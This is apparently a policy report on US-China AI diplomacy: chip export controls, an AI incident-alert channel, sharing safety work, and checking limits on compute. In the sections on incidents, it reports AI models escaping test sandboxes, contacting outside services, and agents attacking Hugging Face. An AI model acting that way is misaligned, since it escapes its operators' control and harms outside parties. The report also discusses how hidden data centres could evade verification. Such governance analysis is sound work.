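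The dispute also hinders joint testing. A Chinese tester who wanted to check Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities would have to send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, which is also how distillation starts. American companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse the access that Chinese researchers say they need. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the two governments could discuss distillation in later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

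### Military systems and Taiwan

Armed forces keep their AI secret because an opponent who knows how a system picks targets can learn to fool it, and one who knows when it fails can choose when to attack. A government that describes its safeguards in detail may also reveal the system's weaknesses.

Taiwan makes cooperation much harder because it is the most likely place for American and Chinese forces to fight. China claims the island, and the United States supplies it with weapons. Officials in both countries are least willing to discuss the systems they would use there to track ships or aim missiles. So the two governments have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not reached an agreement on software that might misread a radar signal in the Taiwan Strait.

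The dispute over Taiwan has also cut off contact when it was most needed, as when China suspended military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit in 2022. Direct lines have failed in other crises. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The AI dialogue more or less leaves military systems aside so that the two governments can cooperate on commercial models, but the November chip rule treats any advanced model as a possible military asset. Each government also has to consider that its rival might be cautious in public and race in secret. Neither would be reassured by the other's perfect record with commercial models, and military programmes are much harder to check than a model that anyone can download.

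### Congress, industry and the Nvidia scandal

American negotiators can offer China little on chips, because many in Congress think the export controls are too weak. The House has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access to chips. Senators have proposed letting Congress review export licences for advanced chips, tracking chips after sale, and making the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

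Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. The result probably won't loosen chip controls, since lawmakers in both parties want strict ones, but it gives Trump's opponents more power to investigate how his officials enforce them. House Democrats have already asked for records on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

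Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China. A Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The scandal soon divided the cabinet. Bessent said the next day that his department and three others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the decision belonged to Commerce (Mollman, 2026, *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy*). The rule that Bessent's department had helped write came out three days later. The *Wall Street Journal* called it "long-awaited" but also a sign of the scandal's influence on policy (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*). The scandal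 probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Washington enforced its security rules less strictly when it wanted good relations. This gives Beijing a reason to bring up chips at every meeting, because it suggests diplomacy can soften the controls.

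Companies lobby for different policies. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China, while OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off Chinese open models. Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia within two weeks of resigning. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that his allies began lobbying within hours of the resignation and that Vice President JD Vance sought assurances for the board that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat.

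Chinese officials saw Washington loosen its chip controls in January and tighten them in November. They could reasonably doubt that an American promise would last past the next scandal or election. China's agencies also disagree about AI, but mostly in private.

### The case against talks

One objection to talks is that they give the country that is behind time to catch up. Trump has said that efforts to constrain AI would benefit only China. In 2024 many Chinese specialists feared the opposite, that Washington wanted to use safety rules to keep China in second place. Both fears are reasonable responses to a proposed slowdown, which could preserve the American lead in models while giving China time to make better chips. They apply less to the dialogue agreed in September, because the two countries can warn each other about accidents without slowing their research.

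Talks can also reveal too much. Jeannette Chu, the former American export control official, argued for dialogue by warning that without it the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reported. That argument would give Chinese officials good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers. American policymakers similarly fear that technical cooperation could help the Chinese military. Negotiators can reduce the risk by choosing their subjects carefully, but they can't remove it, because even a government that warns the other about an escaped model reveals something about what the model can do.

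Critics in Washington also expect Beijing to ask for chips in return for promises on safety. The policy researcher Scott Singer, who supports talks, thinks the United States was right to reject such a deal in 2024. China's commerce ministry still links the two subjects. In October it urged Washington, in a single sentence, to revoke its measures against Chinese AI companies and "make good use" of the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). However, the two sides kept chips out of the New York talks in September. After the November rule, the ministry threatened countermeasures but did not mention ending the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

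Finally, each side accuses the other of failing to keep its word. The ministry said the November rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, though neither government's published text on AI mentions chip controls. Americans can point out that the Chinese military left an emergency line unanswered in 2023. Welch writes that recent engagement has "yielded little other than frustration", but still wants the two governments to build channels now. His reasoning is sound for a modest arrangement such as a warning line, which does little harm if the other side fails to use it. A mutual slowdown would need far more trust, because a country that kept its promise could fall behind one that didn't.

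### The case for talks

The best argument for talks is that an accident in one country can harm the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University wants both governments to signal that they must deal with hacking and biological risks together, according to NPR. Each country can protect its own networks without talking to the other, but it can do so much faster if someone warns it that an escaped agent is already inside them.

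The two governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, which was one of Bessent's reasons for the dialogue. But talks could affect only future releases of open-weight models, and limiting those would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

Each government can also learn from talks how the other thinks. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told NPR that unofficial talks provide "a sort of road map" of how the other side might react. Sun expects official contacts to help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Either side could lie, but a government that hears the same officials regularly can compare those officials' statements with what their country's developers later release.

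Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks an alert system is easily achievable but doubts that it would reduce competition much, because companies in both countries will still press for an advantage. The case for talks is therefore strongest when they have narrow aims, such as exchanging warnings, which could make a race less dangerous without ending it.

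### Does an American lead make talks possible?

Bessent argued in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because America was ahead. The worked example partly supports this, because a country with a comfortable lead loses less if it is cautious while its rival races. If being cautious alone gave it 1 instead of 0, caution would be the better choice once *p* was above one half, rather than two thirds.

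The country that is behind has the opposite problem. If being cautious alone gave it −2, *p* would have to be above four fifths for it to choose caution. An American lead therefore makes caution easier for Washington and harder for Beijing, and an agreement needs both to be cautious. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem as America's "zero sum" approach, meaning its wish to widen the gap.

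The record is also evidence against Bessent's claim, since the United States was ahead in 2024 too and the Geneva talks still failed. By 2026, both governments had seen what Anthropic's Mythos could do to a computer network. Bessent is partly right, because the American lead produced that model, and Beijing had more reason to talk about a dangerous capability it could not yet match.

The opposite view is that talks become more urgent as the gap narrows. The newsletter Transformer predicted that China would become more careful once it had dangerous models of its own, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. Once laboratories in both countries can build such models, a leak or an accident in either country can cause serious damage. In a related argument, Welch urges the two governments to set up channels before the risks become harder to ignore.

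A narrow gap would also make Washington more nervous about falling behind, so greater urgency may not lead to agreement. It is also unclear whether the gap will keep narrowing. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that it could widen in 2027, while GLM-5.4 suggests that Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better design. The November rule will not have its full effect until after mid-February, when foreign data centres will need licences to keep serving their largest Chinese customers.

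## What could the two governments agree, and could each check the other?

The United States and China could most easily agree to warn each other of AI incidents and to exchange testing methods, because neither requires one government to inspect the other. Joint action against criminals and terrorists would require them to share some intelligence. Rules on military AI would be much harder to check, since armed forces keep their software secret. Checking limits on training the most capable models would require inspectors in data centres, who might still miss a hidden site with 10,000 advanced chips.

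| Agreement | What each government discloses | What a cheat gains | How the other might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | That an accident happened, and what it may affect | Avoids embarrassment; hides what a model can do | A victim finds the intruder, or the developer's staff talk |
| Exchange of testing methods | Test designs and standards | Learns without teaching | Results for a model that both have tested don't match |
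| Action against criminals and terrorists | Suspects, methods and warning signs | Can tolerate hackers who attack its rival | Attacks from its territory continue |
| Rules on military AI | Definitions, exercises and perhaps testing procedures | Faster weapons | Often only after an incident |
| Limits on the most capable models | Chips, data centres and training runs | A lead in AI | Inspections, satellites, power records and informants |

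Analysts disagree about whether the talks should aim for agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who discuss both proposals, want only a regular exchange of information for now. Under their approach, each government would adopt any safeguards independently rather than in return for a concession, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

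An exchange of views would commit neither government to anything, so neither could cheat on it. That makes it attractive while trust is low. But a government that relies on the other to warn it needs a firmer commitment.

### What made earlier crisis lines work

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct link between Washington and Moscow in August 1963. It carried text instead of speech, so each leader could write in his own language and translators had time to work. Operators tested it every hour.

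The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked an American navy ship, the USS *Liberty*. Washington told Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. The closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 promise by the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

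The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. Soviet and American warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. Naval officers from both countries met regularly to review the year's incidents, and kept doing so during the tensions of the 1980s. Captains could see for themselves whether the other navy was following the rules.

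American officials have had less success reaching China in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials called their Chinese counterparts for hours without getting an answer. The two presidents already had a hotline, but the armed forces did not agree on one of their own until 2008. That line did not help either in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

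Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences partly to hierarchy. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer" (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The Soviet system was hierarchical too, but the Moscow link was meant for the leaders themselves, and the naval agreement gave officers rules they could follow without asking permission. An AI channel will need one of these solutions. An escaped agent can do damage within minutes, so it would be better to authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge a warning and pass it on to technical staff, without having to state their government's position.

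### How the incident channel could work

The September texts leave the channel's terms open, so the two governments still have to decide what triggers an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A very low threshold would be a mistake, because if it had covered every escape that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded in July, duty officers would have received about ten alerts a day and soon stopped reading them closely.

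Actual damage would also be a poor threshold, because the warning would come late. A sensible rule would require an urgent alert when two conditions are both met. First, an AI system is acting outside its operator's control, or someone has stolen it. Second, the system has reached computers in the other country, could soon do so, or is doing something that the other government could take for a deliberate attack. Less serious cases could go into a monthly notice.

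*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that the recipients could at first be designated contact points in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could later become more formal. A possible model on the US side is the State Department's risk reduction centre, which is staffed around the clock and has exchanged arms control notifications with Moscow since the 1980s. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use it for cyber incidents as well. CAISI could advise the duty officers on technical questions, and the Treasury could continue to lead the wider dialogue.

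The arms control department of China's foreign ministry also works on AI, according to AsiaOne. That department could receive messages, but it would need a technical partner, such as the national cybersecurity emergency team, to get warnings quickly to those at risk, such as power companies.

The first message should be short and in writing. It should give:

- the time of the incident and whether the system is still running
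- the networks it has reached or may reach
- whether the sender believes the cause was an accident, a theft or something still unknown
- signs that would help defenders find the intruder
- a named contact and the time of the next update.

The message does not need to describe how the model got out, what else it can do or how its developer built it. This would fit Kyle Chan's proposal for selective sharing, although even a short warning reveals some information.

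The recipient would acknowledge the message within an hour, search its own networks and report whether it had found anything. The sender would provide updates until the incident was over. Technical staff from both countries would then review the incident together within a month or so, much as the American and Soviet navies reviewed their own incidents. Both governments should also promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions, because otherwise officials would have a good reason not to send one.

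A government could cheat by staying silent about an embarrassing accident, at least until a victim traced the intruder. It could also launch an attack and then report it as an accident. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who proposes a separate military hotline for AI, wants governments to be able to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such a message should give both governments more time, but the recipient should still investigate and defend itself. A government that repeatedly reported hitting valuable targets by accident would soon lose credibility.

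### OpenAI's September pause as a test

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent proposed the alert system in New York, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an isolated test environment and contacted an outside chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It disclosed the incident on 25 September and rated it less severe than earlier ones.

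This incident would not have met a sensible threshold for an urgent alert. OpenAI caught it quickly, there was no known break-in, and Beijing had no reason to take it for an attack. A routine notice would have been appropriate, with almost no downside for Washington because OpenAI published its own account five days later. Still, the reviewers could not have known how far the model had got when they received the alarm. OpenAI should therefore have told an American agency at once, and the agency should have been ready to alert Beijing if the company could not confirm that it had contained the model.

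In practice, OpenAI would have made the most important decision, whether to tell the government, and it is still unclear which American official would have made the next one. A company has commercial reasons to play down its own accidents, so CAISI or another technical agency should make its own assessment. Four days before the escape, OpenAI had already disclosed six other incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By November the company could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

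The attack on Hugging Face in July is a harder test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The attack would easily have met the threshold, but nobody in Washington could have sent an alert during those days.

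A warning can still matter after an incident. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes. 北京商报 reported that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

| Case in 2026 | Urgent alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model, September | No, a routine notice | Caught within minutes, with no known break-in |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Yes | A long attack on a site that Chinese developers use |
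| Anthropic's test escapes | Only if a victim was in China | Models reached real companies, some of which had not noticed |
| Chatbot error over a Chinese cargo ship, spring | No, a case for the military line | The danger came from people acting on a false report |

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on testing, incident reporting and risk classification. The value of both this group and the exchange on testing that Bessent expects would depend on how much the testers could safely share.

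*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of safety work against four dangers. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Area | Assessment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
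| Verification methods | Easier to share | A partner learns about hardware, or hides a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and standards | Easier to share | Governments and companies bend the rules to suit their own industries |
| Shared computers and software | Harder to share | A partner uses them to build more capable models |
| Evaluations | Harder to share | Testers reveal how to draw out a model's full ability |

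Some evaluation methods are riskier to share than others. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. A tester who shares a newer technique of this kind may help the other country improve its models. But testers could compare their checks for false or biased answers with little risk. Bucknall and colleagues also think general testing software such as Britain's Inspect is probably safe to share.

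Standards for incidents carry even less risk and would directly help the channel. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone has to report it, and who receives which information. Verification research is also promising, because both sides are more likely to trust a checking device they designed together. To guard against hidden flaws, the paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people who find weaknesses.

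These are qualitative judgements, and the paper does not measure how useful each area would be. The safest subjects may not be the most valuable. Agreed definitions will not help a tester work out whether a model can design a virus, and the methods that would help are among the ones governments most want to keep secret.

A government could cheat by describing its second-best tests while learning from its partner's best ones. Each could partly check the other by having both countries' testers examine the same open-weight model. If Chinese testers reported that the model could hardly hack, and American testers found that it could take over a small network, either the Chinese methods were poor or the Chinese side was withholding what it knew.

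### Action against criminals and terrorists

Xiao says the clearest opportunity for early cooperation is countering misuse by non-state groups, starting with hacking and biological misuse. The two governments could list types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. They could also work together against fraud and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible.

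The two governments have cooperated on crime before, including illegal drugs and money laundering through cryptocurrency. But they don't always agree on who is a criminal. American officials have accused Chinese contractors of hacking for the state, and Beijing suspects American intelligence agencies of similar work. Criminals would learn nothing new from a list of protected hospitals and power stations, but sharing information about particular hackers could reveal how each government had found them.

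In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. Investigators can often trace an attack to a group, but proving that a government ordered it is much harder. A promise to act on requests for help would be easier to check. If Washington reported a server that criminals were using and it was still running a month later, American officials would know that the arrangement was not working.

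### Rules on military AI

Jiang proposes that neither country should let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack the other's nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health care. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also says both countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", or they could use the term for very different levels of autonomy.

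Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and it would be very hard to check whether either was following the rules. The traces of a cyberattack may identify the attacker's tools, but they don't show whether an officer approved it. A government that cheated could also respond faster, since an automatic system can act before the other side's officers have read the first alarm. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute finds signs that both countries are bringing AI deeper into nuclear-related systems, even though they agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

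Rules about visible behaviour would be more practical because crews could see most violations themselves, which is also why the 1972 naval agreement worked. The United States and China already have understandings from 2014 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. They could extend these to uncrewed vessels and drones, with minimum distances and agreed signals, and announce exercises that involve autonomous systems. Neither government would have to reveal how its drones choose targets, which would make such rules easier to accept but also limit what they could prevent.

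### Who wants limits on the most capable models?

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has published one of the more detailed proposals, known as Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains how each country would declare its computing power during the pause. Inspectors would count chips, and developers could train models only in audited data centres.

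*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. Its inspectors would be on site continuously. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and someone would check that they stayed off.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would address the danger more directly than a limit on chips. But a government could check it only by testing the other country's unreleased models, and neither government has offered such access.

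The reward for cheating would be much larger here than in any other agreement, because a country that secretly kept training could take the lead while its rival had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a deal between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, inspectors would have almost no time to detect the cheating.

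### How inspectors would check a limit

Most proposals regulate chips because frontier training needs so many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight such proposals and divides verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding any that a country has hidden.

The simplest check is to watch known chips, provided both governments let inspectors in. Cameras and inspectors can confirm that nobody has moved the chips, while meters on the power and network cables give clues about what the chips are doing. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors start from one copy, repeat the declared steps and check that the result matches the next copy. As a last resort, someone can cut power to the chips.

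Mechanisms built into chips would reduce the need for people on site. A chip might report its location, or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. These mechanisms need tamper-resistant hardware or software, which researchers are still developing. Each government would also worry that the other could use the mechanisms to switch off its computers.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to factories in China, which is building its own chip industry.

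*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and what for. It selects methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls, and says they could also help monitor an international agreement. Beijing may find these methods hard to accept in an agreement, because Washington would first have used them to keep chips out of China.

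### Could a country hide a data centre?

Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of any such agreement. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

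Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In one study, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

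Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do factories and cryptocurrency miners. Inspectors would also need to get the records from local power companies, and a cheating government could falsify them.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit the two governments choose. Proposals usually limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If each chip at a hidden site achieved 40% of that, the number of seconds the site needed to reach the limit would be the limit divided by the product of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> and the number of chips.

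| Limit on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

The Scher treaty would prohibit training above the first of these limits, so a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it within a month. Two other proposals use the highest limit. A country would need about 100,000 chips to break that limit within a year, and a site of that size is difficult to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule it out. But a high limit also permits much more capable models. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so the limit has to fall, and smaller sites could then break it.

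The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do after finding a violation.

| Method | What it can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Follow new chips from a few factories | Older chips with unknown owners or locations |
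| Inspecting data centres | Confirm what is at a declared site | Permission, and ways to protect secrets |
| Satellites | Find most sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites |
| Power records | Show large, steady loads | Proof that the load is AI; honest records |
| On-chip mechanisms | Some location checks within about a year | Tamper-proof designs that both countries trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reveal sites that leave few physical traces | Protection for people who report their own government |

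Whistleblowers could partly make up for the limits of satellites. A secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might report it. But a small site employs fewer people who could do so. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about it could also be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. An agreement would have to give whistleblowers a legal way to report, which would be a large concession for either government, especially China's.

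*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips because finding secret data centres looks very difficult. It also lists methods that researchers need to start developing early to have ready in time, and warns that highly capable AI might help a country defeat the checks. Governments might also try to limit research on better training methods, but ideas are harder to count than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check such limits and acknowledges that its findings could guide evaders.
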